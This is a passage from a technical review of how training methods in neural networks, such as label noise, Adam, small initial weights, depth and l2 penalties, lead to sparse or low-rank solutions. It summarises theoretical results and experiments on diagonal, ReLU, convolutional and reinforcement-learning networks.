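Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens in general networks. The noise in each stored weight is proportional to how strongly that weight affects the outputs on the training examples, so they expect noise to shrink these effects wherever they aren't needed to fit the data. In a ReLU network, this favours neurons that are active on few examples. The resulting features are sparse in that only a few distinct ones are active for a given input. This is closer to the ephemeral sparsity that Hoefler and colleagues describe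 than to a network with few non-zero weights.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the idea on networks of increasing complexity and found that longer phases with large steps gave sparser features. For ResNet-18, an image network, changing the step size and schedule reduced the test error on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 12%. These runs used weight decay but no momentum and no augmentation (artificial variation of the training images). Since weight decay also encourages sparsity, the implicit effect of the steps may not account for the whole improvement. They did not prove the conjecture.

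### Label noise in fully connected networks

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a wide, fully connected, single-output linear network that starts in the kernel regime. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, gradient flow conserves ‖w‖² − a², but finite noisy steps break this conservation law too. Because a starts small, the noise mostly shrinks w.

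Once both are small, the network enters the rich regime, and every neuron's incoming weights turn towards the direction of the true weights. The number of steps needed to leave the kernel regime is proportional to 1/(σ²γ²), where σ is the size of the label noise, so doubling the noise cuts the number of steps to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues' proof of the second phase covers only gradient descent without noise.

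This sparsity differs from the kind in diagonal networks, because neurons that all point in the same direction make the first-layer matrix close to rank one. The theory also assumes a very large data set, so there is no choice between sparse and dense effective weights, and the noise instead changes how the layers store the solution.

Their image experiments bear more directly on prunability. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes without weight decay or momentum, and at each step changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. The resulting networks were about 1.5 percentage points more accurate on new images than networks trained with correct labels, and they were also more accurate when both were pruned to the same number of weights. Because there was no weight decay, this is cleaner evidence for an effect of noise than the ResNet-18 result of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

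### Adam under label noise

Several earlier analyses show that, with label noise, stochastic gradient descent keeps moving slowly after it has fitted the data, towards exact fits with a smaller sum of curvatures over all directions. In the three-input example, this sum can be as low as 6.2 for the one-input fit and 8.8 for the two-input fit, so label noise favours the sparser fit. Large full-batch steps also favour flat solutions, but they limit only the largest curvature, which is lower for the two-input fit.

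Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, study the optimizer Adam under the same kind of noise. They show that near an exact fit, rescaling the gradients makes Adam reduce the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along the individual stored weights.

In their two-layer diagonal network, each effective weight is u² − v² and the inputs are 1 or −1. At a balanced minimum of the penalty, either u or v is zero, and the curvature along the other is proportional to the size of the effective weight. Stochastic gradient descent penalises the sum of these curvatures, which gives the l1 norm, while Adam penalises the sum of their square roots, which gives the lp penalty with p = ½. Adam produces this penalty with two layers, whereas weight decay needs four factors per weight.

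An experiment tested this with 10,000 inputs, 50 of them relevant. With Adam, the test error dropped suddenly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while with stochastic gradient descent it fell more gradually as examples were added. With a variant of Adam that has an adjustable exponent, the error dropped just as suddenly even when the exponent made the predicted penalty close to the l1 norm, so p = ½ may not be what matters most. The theorem also describes only where training can come to rest, which may be a local minimum, as with other penalties with p below 1.

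Adam's advantage depends on the sparsity being in the same coordinates as the stored weights. In matrix factorization with label noise, where the true matrix had low rank, Adam had a higher test error than stochastic gradient descent at both two and five layers. Low rank depends on directions that mix many stored weights, but Adam scales each weight separately, which doesn't favour low rank.

### Predicting the path without running it

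García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that when there are many inputs, quantities such as the test error and the average curvature follow deterministic curves during stochastic gradient descent, even with a fixed step size. Their equations predict these curves without simulating the individual steps, and in experiments the predictions remain accurate even when the steps are too large for training to converge. With small enough steps and a particular starting point, the continuous model converges to zero error exponentially fast.

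These results could make large-step effects easier to analyse, but they don't yet show which exact fit training tends to reach. This is because every step uses a new random example, and with unlimited data there is only one set of effective weights to find.

### Where depth enters

Only two of these studies vary depth, and neither isolates its effect on sparsity. Li, Wen and Lyu compare two and five layers in matrix factorization, where Adam does worse at both depths. Pesme and colleagues extend their formula to deeper diagonal networks in an appendix. The main results on Gain and Drift, the high-dimensional limit, and the theory of Zhang and colleagues are all for two-layer networks. The image experiments vary the training procedure within a given network, so they don't measure what depth contributes.

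Noise may not help deeper networks in the same way. In a three-layer network, the noise in each factor is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three factors have size w, the noise relative to each factor is proportional to w, so it barely affects factors that are already small. In a two-layer network, the relative noise is the same at every size.

Noise also affects the penalty less evenly with three layers than with two. With two layers, noise shrinks each input's effective start according to the total loss over the run, which is the same for every input. With three layers, the corresponding total weights the loss by the current size of the input's factor. Inputs the network already uses have larger factors, so noise can raise their penalty more than that of unused inputs, much as large full-batch steps do with two layers. Pesme and colleagues assume convergence in the three-layer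 case and don't estimate the size of the effect, so it remains open whether noise makes a three-layer diagonal network sparser.

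## ReLU networks trained from small initial weights

The layers of a linear network multiply into a fixed set of effective weights, whereas a ReLU network has no such set because different inputs activate different neurons. Much of the linear account still holds when training starts from very small weights, but the resulting sparsity is mostly that the neurons' weight vectors point in only a few distinct directions.

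### A flat region around zero

In a ReLU network with N ≥ 2 layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^N and the output's gradient with respect to the weights by c^(N−1). The gradient of the loss is therefore zero when all the weights are zero, even though the network then outputs zero for every input. This point is a saddle because moving away from it in some directions lowers the loss.

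As in the linear model, the time needed to leave the saddle depends on the size of the initial weights differently in networks with two layers than in those with three or more. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) show in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that with N ≥ 3 layers, this time is proportional to 1/size^(N−2), where size is that of the initial weights, if those weights already have the right proportions. Halving such weights in a six-layer network therefore makes leaving the saddle take 16 times as long.

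The conservation law for linear networks also holds for ReLU networks. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers constant. Rawal and DeWeese derive the exact rate at which this difference drifts for other activation functions σ. The rate depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which is zero for the ReLU. For tanh at z = 0.1, the magnitude of this expression is less than 1% of the neuron's output.

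A ReLU network is nonlinear however small its weights are, because the ReLU's kink at zero has the same shape at every scale. Its training therefore depends from the first step on which examples activate each neuron. A tanh network with tiny weights behaves almost exactly like a linear one as it leaves the saddle, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero.

### Neurons turn before they grow

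Take a two-layer ReLU network and one of its neurons, with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. While the network's output is close to zero, the error on each example is close to its label, and the neurons don't affect one another. Let D be the sum of label times input over the examples that activate the neuron, divided by the total number of examples. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error,

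dw/dt = a · D and da/dt = w · D.

If a is positive, w turns towards D. D changes only when w turns far enough for the neuron to start or stop responding to an example.

Suppose there are two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both have target 1. For a neuron that responds to both, D is (0.8, 0.4). A neuron with positive a that responds only to the first turns towards (1, 0), which has a positive dot product with the second input, so the neuron soon responds to both. All neurons with positive a that respond to either example therefore turn towards (2, 1). Nearly all neurons with negative a turn away until they respond to neither example, and then stop moving permanently.

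w turns toward (2, 1) while the weights are still tiny. If w starts with length 10⁻⁶ at 60 degrees from (2, 1), and a starts at 10⁻⁶, then w is within one degree of (2, 1) after 5 units of time. By then the weights have grown about 66-fold, to less than 10⁻⁴. At that rate, they need about 16 units to reach ordinary size. Smaller starting weights increase the time needed for growth but don't change the time needed for turning.

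*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that this early alignment occurs in two-layer ReLU networks for a broad class of data sets, in both regression and classification. Neurons can usually align with only a few directions. Most studies that follow all of training, on specially chosen data, find only one or two.

In the example, a single direction is enough to fit the data because both inputs have the same overlap with (2, 1). The aligned neurons grow together until they fit both targets, and the network computes the same function as a single neuron. On other data, alignment can prevent a fit, because once the neurons have turned towards a few directions, none may be left in a direction required to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple data set on which training from small weights never reaches zero loss,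 even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time.

### Why the loss falls in steps

After the first group of neurons has grown, training often stalls again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* explains this by comparing wide networks with narrow ones. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best fit, with an outgoing weight of 2. Replacing that neuron with two copies, with outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5, gives a wider network with the same output, and the gradient is still zero. But moving the copies apart can usually lower the loss, so the wider network's stationary point is typically a saddle.

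ReLU neurons whose weights are positive multiples of one another also stay that way under gradient flow. A closely aligned group therefore acts much like a single neuron until small differences within it have grown or another group emerges. Each of these changes lowers the loss and leads to another plateau. The network's function gains kinks as training proceeds.

These results about stationary points and groups hold for ReLU networks, but the paper's detailed analysis of how training moves between plateaus covers only linear and quadratic networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

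### Low rank without zeros

A low-rank matrix has few non-zero singular values, but its entries need not be sparse, so pruning individual weights can raise its rank. Suppose two aligned neurons have incoming weights (2, 1) and (4, 2). The matrix with these rows has singular values 5 and 0, so its rank is one. Setting the smallest weight, 1, to zero changes the singular values to about 4.8 and 0.8, which raises the rank to two.

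An engineer can still compress a low-rank matrix by storing it as a product of thinner matrices. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank one then takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million.

A layer whose weight matrix has rank one may still need more than one neuron. The two neurons above respond to the same inputs, so a single neuron could replace them. If the second had weights (−4, −2), the matrix would still have rank one, but the neurons would respond to opposite inputs, and merging them would change the function.

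### Leaving the first saddle in a deep network

The claim that depth strengthens the preference for low rank comes from work on matrix factorization. Arora and colleagues showed in 2019 that as layers are added, the small singular values of the product of all the layers lag further behind the large ones. Bantzis and colleagues study the matrix in each layer of a deep ReLU network as training leaves the saddle at zero.

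They define an escape direction as a set of proportions among the stored weights that stays fixed while the weights grow. Each escape direction has a speed, and their main theorem concerns the fastest one. It bounds the share of a layer's squared singular values that doesn't belong to the largest. In layer ℓ, counted from the input, this share is at most

8c/(√ℓ − c),

provided that ℓ is larger than c². The number c depends on the data and the escape speed. The second singular value is therefore smaller than the first by a factor that grows at least like ℓ^(1/4). The same bound applies to the share of the signal that the ReLU removes, so deep layers are also nearly linear.

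The proof depends on how much signal each layer can pass on. In the fastest direction, every layer has the same sum of squared weights, which we can set to 1. A rank-one layer can then pass on a signal at full strength, but a layer with two equal singular values passes on only 71% of its strength, and ten such layers leave only 3%. Adding layers never lowers the fastest speed, so only a limited number of layers can weaken the signal this way. Once the signal is close to rank one, it stays that way in later layers, so the high-rank layers come first.

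The theorem describes a trend but doesn't come close to predicting what happens in networks of practical depth. The bound falls below 100% only when ℓ is larger than 81c². Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points on a circle whose labels alternate between 1 and −1, where a three-layer network can escape at speed ½. At that speed c is about 38, so the bound is uninformative before roughly layer 115,000. Another of their results is much tighter, but it concerns the matrix of a layer's outputs on the training examples instead of its weights. For the same data, at most 55 layers can have output matrices with more than 10% of the sum of their squared singular values outside the largest, however deep the network is. The result doesn't identify which layers these are.

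The eight-point example also shows that the first layer need not have rank one. If every layer has rank one, the three-layer network can escape at a speed of at most 0.414, but a first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. In simulations restricted to weights of fixed total size, wider networks reached the faster direction more often. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that wide networks reach the fastest direction in general. Finding this direction is known to be computationally hard even for shallow networks, so the width required could be enormous in the worst case.

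They also trained six-layer networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The weights started with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the step size shrank as the weights grew. On MNIST, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first saddle, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. This is direct evidence of low rank at a depth the theorem doesn't usefully cover.

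The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small starting weights to learn in clear steps, whereas in linear networks small starting weights are enough. Adding layers also changes the functions the network can express, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth on training.

They conjecture that the quantity that grows step by step is the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function can pass. A function of ten inputs that depends only on their sum has bottleneck rank one, even if its dependence on the sum is complicated. The conjecture would allow a few high-rank layers near the input while the rest of the network stays simple.

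### Neurons that stay switched off

In some networks, starting from small weights leaves many individual weights close to zero. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, trained a two-layer network whose neurons square their weighted sums. The network had 20 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and its 100 training examples were labelled by a network with two neurons. Just before training left the first saddle, only one neuron, with 21 of the network's 1,050 weights, had weights noticeably different from zero. The same was true 5,000 steps later, when training reached the next saddle.

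A three-layer version with 20 neurons in each hidden layer gave a similar result. One neuron was active in each hidden layer, which left 22 of the 820 weights in use.

The pattern persists for the same reason a weight split into factors can't leave zero. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, their gradients are zero too. Kumar and Haupt prove that neurons close to this state stay close to it until training nears the next saddle, if the initial weights are small enough and training first turns towards a suitable stable direction.

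Kumar and Haupt's theorem requires the gradient to change continuously, which excludes the ReLU, so they ran experiments on a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons and a three-layer one with hidden layers of 20 and 30 neurons. The weights became only approximately sparse, and more neurons stayed active than with squaring activations. Neurons with small weights before the escape still appeared to have small weights at the next saddle, but this evidence is only suggestive because they judged it from plots.

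Growth rates help explain why squaring leaves fewer active neurons. In a two-layer ReLU network, aligned neurons grow exponentially at the same rate, so a neuron that starts half as large as another stays half as large. Squaring makes the growth rate increase with the neuron's size, as in a product of three factors. By the time a neuron that starts at 0.01 has reached ordinary size, one that starts at 0.005 has only doubled. ReLU training therefore tends to produce many neurons with the same direction, while squaring tends to produce one large neuron.

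The persistence result doesn't imply that the final network is sparse. In a two-weight example from the same paper, the stored weights first approach (2, 0) and then move to (2, 1). As in the incremental learning of the linear model, a weight stays small only if the network can fit the data without it.

### A low-rank fit that training misses

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023) prove in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* that training can avoid low rank even when a low-rank fit exists. Their network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and is trained on two examples. The two input vectors have length 1 and are strictly between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and neither label is a multiple of the other.

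A first layer of rank one can fit these data if its neurons point in exactly opposite directions, each responding to one example. But gradient flow from small weights never reaches this fit, because a neuron that responds to only one example can move only along that example's input. The two neurons end up pointing roughly towards the two inputs, which are less than 180 degrees apart, so the first layer has rank two.

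In many cases, the final matrix is not close to rank one. Timor and colleagues proved that, for inputs 120 degrees apart, training has at least a 22% chance of fitting the data with a first layer far from rank one. In an experiment with inputs about 91 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and none of those 79 ended with a matrix close to low rank.

This result is evidence against a bias toward low rank in ReLU training, but not against a bias toward few neurons. The rank-one fit also needs both neurons, so it is no sparser by neuron count. A linear network would need rank two to fit the same data, so it would not find a lower-rank solution either.

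Timor and colleagues also prove a positive result for deep networks. Suppose a network with k layers fits the data, and the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer is at most B. Among deeper networks of at least the same width that fit the data, take the one with the smallest total sum of squared weights. In each of its layers, divide the largest singular value by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 0.71 for a matrix with two equal singular values. If the deeper network has N layers, the average ratio is at least

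(1/B)^(k/N).

With k = 3 and B = 2, the bound is 0.81 for 10 layers, 0.93 for 30 and 0.98 for 100. As with escape directions, the argument is that rank-one layers pass on the most signal for a given sum of squares. The theorem applies to regression and requires mild conditions on the data. The classification version is weaker, with a bound that approaches only 0.71 as depth grows.

Neither version shows that gradient training reaches these networks. In regression, gradient flow isn't known to favour the smallest sum of squares in a ReLU network. Weight decay does, but training may still stop at another solution. In classification, gradient flow approaches a stationary point of the corresponding margin problem, which may not be the optimum. The positive result is therefore stronger evidence for a link between depth, weight decay and low rank than for a bias of gradient descent alone.

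### Standard initialization

Engineers rarely start from weights this small. For a ReLU layer with 1,000 inputs, a common standard deviation is about 0.045, which is 45 times the value in the MNIST experiment. Over six layers, this makes the initial output nearly ten billion times larger. Training then starts far from the saddle at zero, so the results on early alignment and the first escape no longer apply.

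In very wide networks, standard initialization can lead to the kernel regime. If 10,000 hidden neurons fit the data together, each needs to change by only about 1%, which rotates its weight vector by less than a degree. The neurons therefore stay close to their random initial directions, and the weight matrices keep their full rank. Boursier and Flammarion note that training in this regime provably reaches zero loss, so it avoids the failures that early alignment can cause, but it also loses the sparsity.

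Networks of practical width needn't stay in the kernel regime. Bantzis and colleagues list large steps, gradient noise, weight decay and long training on classification tasks as other ways to leave it. A network that starts with standard weights can therefore become sparse or low-rank, but the theory of the first saddle doesn't explain why.

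## Image networks: inactive filters and prunable weights

Image networks that start from standard weights can end up very sparse or fairly dense, depending on the training method and what researchers count. Mehta and colleagues trained networks in which most filters switched off. Schoots and colleagues found that wider networks need many more weights to keep their accuracy, which we would not expect if training found a small solution and left the rest of the network unused. These results conflict less than they seem to, because only Mehta and colleagues used an l2 penalty or weight decay, and they counted filters instead of weights.

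### Filters that stop responding

Mehta and colleagues mainly studied a network with seven convolutional layers, which have 1,856 filters in total, followed by two fully connected layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

After each convolution, batch normalization rescales each filter's output to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch, then multiplies it by a trainable number γ and adds another, β. The sum then goes through a ReLU, so if γ is positive, the filter responds only where its normalized output is above −β/γ.

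Mehta and colleagues count a filter as inactive if γ is between −0.001 and 0.001. They get almost the same totals if they instead count filters whose output never exceeds 10⁻¹² on any training image. Setting the inactive filters to zero hardly changes the test error, so the exact threshold matters little here.

| Optimizer and regularizer | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
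|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, l2 penalty 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, l2 penalty 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| Adam, no regularizer | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, l2 penalty 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, weight decay 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

SGD here is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Its best test error on CIFAR-10 was also 10.5%, but with no inactive filters. Neither optimizer produced inactive filters without a regularizer, so the lag of small weights behind large ones isn't enough to produce them in these networks.

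Deleting the inactive 70% of filters removes 90% of the convolutional weights. The share of weights is larger because deleting a filter also deletes the weights applied to its output in the next layer.

### Why seldom-used filters disappear

Mehta and colleagues propose an explanation based on how often a filter responds. A ReLU passes no gradient back where its output is zero, so a filter that responds to few images gets little gradient from the loss. The regularizer, however, pulls γ towards zero at every step. If this pull is stronger than the loss gradients that would restore γ, the filter weakens until it responds to no images, after which only the regularizer acts on it.

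Adam greatly strengthens the effect of an l2 penalty on such filters. The penalty adds a multiple of each weight to its gradient, and Adam then divides the sum by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose γ is 1, the penalty strength is 0.0001 and the learning rate is 0.001. If the loss gradients are typically around 0.01, the penalty lowers γ by about 0.00001 per step. If they are only around 0.00001, the penalty makes up most of the gradient, so Adam scales it up to nearly a full step of 0.001, and γ can fall from 1 to almost zero in roughly 1,000 steps.

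Mehta and colleagues define weight decay as shrinking each weight by a fixed percentage after Adam's step, so Adam's rescaling doesn't affect it. With a strength of 0.0001, it would shrink γ by only about 10% in 1,000 steps. SGD with an l2 penalty of the same strength would shrink γ by about the same amount at the learning rate they used.

That is still fast enough to remove a filter with no loss gradient, since a full run on CIFAR-10 takes more than 300,000 steps. SGD removed no filters at this strength, so its filters must have kept receiving useful gradients. Adam with weight decay removed 40% of its filters, even though its decay was no faster. This gap can't come from the penalty's interaction with Adam, so it points to a difference in what the filters learn.

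In *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019) found that with a weak penalty, all the β values in the sixth layer were negative under Adam, while some were positive under SGD. A filter with a negative β and a positive γ is more selective, meaning it responds to fewer images. They treat Adam's tendency to learn selective filters as a secondary hypothesis that needs further study.

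Further tests support the l2 penalty explanation. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, divides by the largest past average of the squared gradients, so it doesn't enlarge the steps of a filter whose gradients have become small. On CIFAR-100 it left 13% of filters inactive, compared with 47% for Adam, and its test error was slightly lower. Reducing the learning rate of γ to a tenth also lowered the share of inactive filters, to 33%.

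A leaky ReLU made much less difference. It multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so a filter always receives some gradient. With a multiplier of 0.01, 41% of filters still became inactive. If most filters became inactive because of an unlucky step from which they couldn't recover, the leaky ReLU should have kept more of them active.

Weight decay also acts as an l1 penalty on neurons in ordinary ReLU networks, but the argument for this doesn't carry over to networks with batch normalization. All the γ and β values in a layer can shrink together without changing the network's output, because the next layer's normalization restores the scale. The penalty can therefore fall without any filter becoming inactive. Which filters become inactive depends on how fast they shrink relative to one another.

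### Which layers lose most

Adam and SGD remove filters from different parts of the network. The table shows the share of inactive filters in each layer on CIFAR-10, with an l2 penalty of 0.0001 for Adam and 0.001 for SGD.

| Layer | Filters | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 44% | 86% |
| 2 | 128 | 22% | 61% |
| 3 | 128 | 6% | 53% |
| 4 | 256 | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 256 | 54% | 65% |
| 6 | 512 | 96% | 4% |
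| 7 | 512 | 95% | 0% |

In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, training with Adam switched off 95% to 99% of the filters in each of the last six. This does not establish an effect of depth, because the last layers are also the widest and are where Adam's filters are more selective than SGD's.

When VGG-16 was trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 160 images, 83% of its filters became inactive and its test error was 6.5%. Mehta and colleagues compared this with an explicit pruning method, which removed 37% of the filters and had an error of 6.6%.

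### Batch size, network width and harder tasks

Larger batches keep more filters active. With Adam and the same number of steps on CIFAR-100, 57% of filters in the seven-layer network became inactive with batches of 20 images and 29% with batches of 160. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a filter that responds to 1% of images gets a gradient from about 18% of batches of 20 but from 80% of batches of 160.

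Filters are also more likely to stay active on harder tasks. With batches of 40, VGG-16 lost 86% of its filters on CIFAR-10, 76% on CIFAR-100 and 61% on Tiny ImageNet. On the full ImageNet it lost 292 of 4,224, or about 7%, and the seven-layer network lost almost none. The full ImageNet runs also used a tenth of the learning rate used in the other runs, which slows the loss of filters, so task difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

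To test the effect of difficulty more cleanly, Mehta and colleagues trained the seven-layer network on computer-generated pictures of the same objects with plain or cluttered backgrounds. The network lost 70% of its filters with plain backgrounds and 57% with cluttered ones. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019) extend the study to ResNet-50 in *Emergence of Implicit Filter Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

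Widening the seven-layer network mostly adds inactive filters. On CIFAR-10, a version with 480 filters had about 370 active, one with 960 had about 470, and the full network with 1,856 had about 560. The total grew almost fourfold, while the number of active filters grew by about half. The task seems to require a fairly stable number of filters, at least when the network is trained with Adam and an l2 penalty.

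### Wider networks that keep more weights

Schoots and colleagues found a very different relationship between width and sparsity in networks trained without a regularizer. They trained three types of network at widths from 0.1 to 5 times a standard size, then measured effective density, the share of weights left when pruning has lowered accuracy by 5%. They pruned without retraining because they wanted to measure the solution training had produced, not the smallest network that could do the task.

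The fully connected networks are versions of LeNet-300-100 trained on MNIST with SGD. The convolutional networks have two convolutional layers and were trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam or Adagrad (another optimizer that rescales gradients). The ResNets are small variants of ResNet-18 and were also trained on CIFAR-10, but with SGD.

| Width | Fully connected | Convolutional, Adam | Convolutional, Adagrad | ResNet |
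|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.6% | 77.8% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.0% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 32.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

At normal width, the fully connected network keeps about 115,000 of its 266,200 weights. At five times the width, it keeps about 622,000 of 1,931,000, an effective density of 32.2%. The density would be 6% if training always found a solution of the same size as at normal width. The wider network also keeps more weights than the double-width network has before pruning (592,400), even though the double-width network can learn the same task.

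Density falls somewhat as the fully connected networks get wider. At five times the normal width, they have 7.3 times as many weights before pruning and 5.4 times as many after. In the ResNets, the two counts grow almost exactly in proportion.

These results rule out a fixed-size solution for the networks that Schoots and colleagues trained. They don't contradict the finding that Adam with an l2 penalty removes filters, since Mehta and colleagues also saw no inactive filters without a regularizer. They also don't contradict the theory of small starting weights, because Schoots and colleagues used standard initialization. The results don't show how depth affects sparsity, because all the networks of a given type have the same number of layers.

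### What effective density can and can't show

A network can have a high effective density even if it computes a simple function. Suppose a small network has one useful neuron with an outgoing weight of 1, and a wider network has five identical copies of that neuron, each with an outgoing weight of 0.2. Both networks compute the same function. But the copies all have equal weights, and deleting four of them without retraining would remove 80% of the output.

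A wide two-layer diagonal network, where each effective weight is the sum of several products uv, behaves similarly. Gradient flow multiplies u + v by the same factor in every pair for a given input, so all the pairs for a relevant input grow together. The share of large stored weights stays about the same however many pairs there are, even if the effective weights are sparse. With three or more factors in each product and small starting weights, the largest product should outgrow the others, and widening the network should leave more stored weights unused. Testing this would require varying depth as well as width.

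A moderate effective density is also weak evidence that training made weights small. Schoots and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly from an interval around zero. The smallest half of such weights accounts for only one eighth of their sum of squares, so a layer could lose that half with a fairly modest change in its output, even if training had not shrunk any weights.

Pruning by size can also overstate the number of weights a network needs. As Schoots and colleagues note, some small weights may be crucial and some large ones unimportant, so a better search might find a smaller subnetwork with the same accuracy.

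They considered three explanations for the stable densities. One is that weights that start small stay small, which would fix the prunable share before training. To test this, they measured how much the smallest 40% of weights before training overlapped with the smallest 40% afterwards. The overlap expected by chance was 16%. It was only 7% in the first layer of the standard fully connected network, and about 59% in the convolutional layers of the network trained with Adam.

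The 59% and the 16% can't be on the same scale, because two groups that each contain 40% of the weights can share at most 40% of all weights. The chance level is 40% if the overlap is a share of one group, and 25% if it is a share of the two groups combined. Either way, 59% is above chance and 7% is below it, so starting weights may help explain the density of the convolutional networks, but probably not that of the fully connected ones.

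The choice of initialization had a small effect. Schoots and colleagues compared Glorot initialization, which sets the size of the starting weights from a layer's numbers of inputs and outputs, with He initialization, which uses only the number of inputs and gives larger weights. He initialization led to higher densities, and the difference grew with width.

The difference in starting weight size also grows with width. In the first layer of the fully connected network, He weights start about 18% larger than Glorot weights at normal width and 71% larger at five times that width. Larger starting weights should make a network denser, so the trend agrees with the theory, although other differences between the schemes could contribute. Schoots and colleagues consider the effect too small for initialization to be the main cause of the high densities.

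Their other two explanations are that wider networks learn different functions, and that wider networks use the extra neurons to separate features that a narrower network would combine. The widest fully connected networks correctly classified similar sets of validation images, but the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by width. The researchers found only indirect evidence on whether wider networks separate features, and they left both explanations open.

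### Channels in narrow ten-layer networks

De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, studied networks in which sparsity is more likely to come from the product of many layers. Their fully connected ReLU networks have ten hidden layers, mostly with about ten neurons each, and start with small weights between −0.05 and 0.05.

They describe each neuron by its connectivity r, the share of the total absolute weight entering its layer that goes to that neuron, multiplied by the share leaving the layer that comes from it. If all ten neurons in a layer are equal, each has a connectivity of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Near this starting point, their approximate equation for the connectivity of neuron j simplifies to

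dr_j/dt = r_j · (c_j − Σ c_i √r_i),

where the sum runs over the neurons in the layer and c_i reflects the effect of neighbouring layers on neuron i. While all the connectivities are equal, the sum is simply the average of the c values. A neuron with an above-average c therefore gains connectivity at the expense of the rest of the layer.

This again happens because each weight's gradient is scaled by the other weights it multiplies. A neuron with strong incoming weights gets larger gradients for its outgoing weights, so strongly connected neurons in one layer tend to connect to strongly connected neurons in the next. The theory predicts that this forms a channel of strong weights from input to output.

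De Jong and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of four data sets and mainly analysed those with above-median accuracy. Neurons with a large share of the incoming weight also tended to have a large share of the outgoing weight. When the researchers removed all weights of below-average size, fewer neurons were still connected to the output than before training. Later in training, the channel tended to alternate between wider and narrower layers.

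These channels became weaker as the starting weights grew, in further runs with standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.6. The main experiment used a standard deviation of about 0.03, while He initialization would give about 0.45 for a layer with ten inputs. The weakening agrees with the theory of small starting weights and may help explain why the networks that Schoots and colleagues trained stayed dense.

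De Jong and colleagues describe the channels as independent of the training data, and the channels appeared on all four data sets. But networks with an accuracy below 20% had no visible channel, so channels may form only when a network learns something. Some networks with large starting weights reached high accuracy without meeting the conditions for channels, so channels don't seem to be necessary for learning. The experiments don't vary the number of hidden layers in a controlled way, so they can't show whether a shallower network would form weaker channels.

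### Few active neurons above frozen features

Norton (2026) found sparsity in networks that learn to play Atari games by trial and error (*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Three convolutional layers turn the screen into 3,136 features, and two fully connected layers with 64 neurons each use these features to choose an action. In the frozen version, the convolutional layers keep their random starting weights, and only the later layers learn.

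Norton counts a neuron as active if its average output is above 0.01. In the paper's detailed results for Pong without added randomness, five frozen runs played at expert level with 3 to 8 active neurons in the first fully connected layer, while networks with trainable convolutional layers used 58 to 64. The paper's summary instead gives 1 to 3 for the frozen runs. The runs with only one or two active neurons used random repeats of the previous action, and on average they lost.

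Harder games needed more neurons. Frozen networks used 19 to 26 in Breakout without random repeats and 42 in Space Invaders. Norton checked that the inactive neurons were unnecessary by switching them off. In a Pong run with three active neurons, switching off the other 61 lowered the average score only from 15.2 to 14.8. Switching off the three active neurons lowered it to −21, the worst possible score.

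Each active neuron can still receive input from all 3,136 features, so the sparsity is in the number of neurons, not their incoming weights. Norton also tested whether the number of active neurons depends on the layer's width. One Pong run with 32 neurons in the layer had 5 active neurons, three runs with 64 had 3, 6 and 8, and two runs with 128 had 5 and 14. The number varies a lot between runs of the same width, but six runs are too few to rule out a moderate increase with width.

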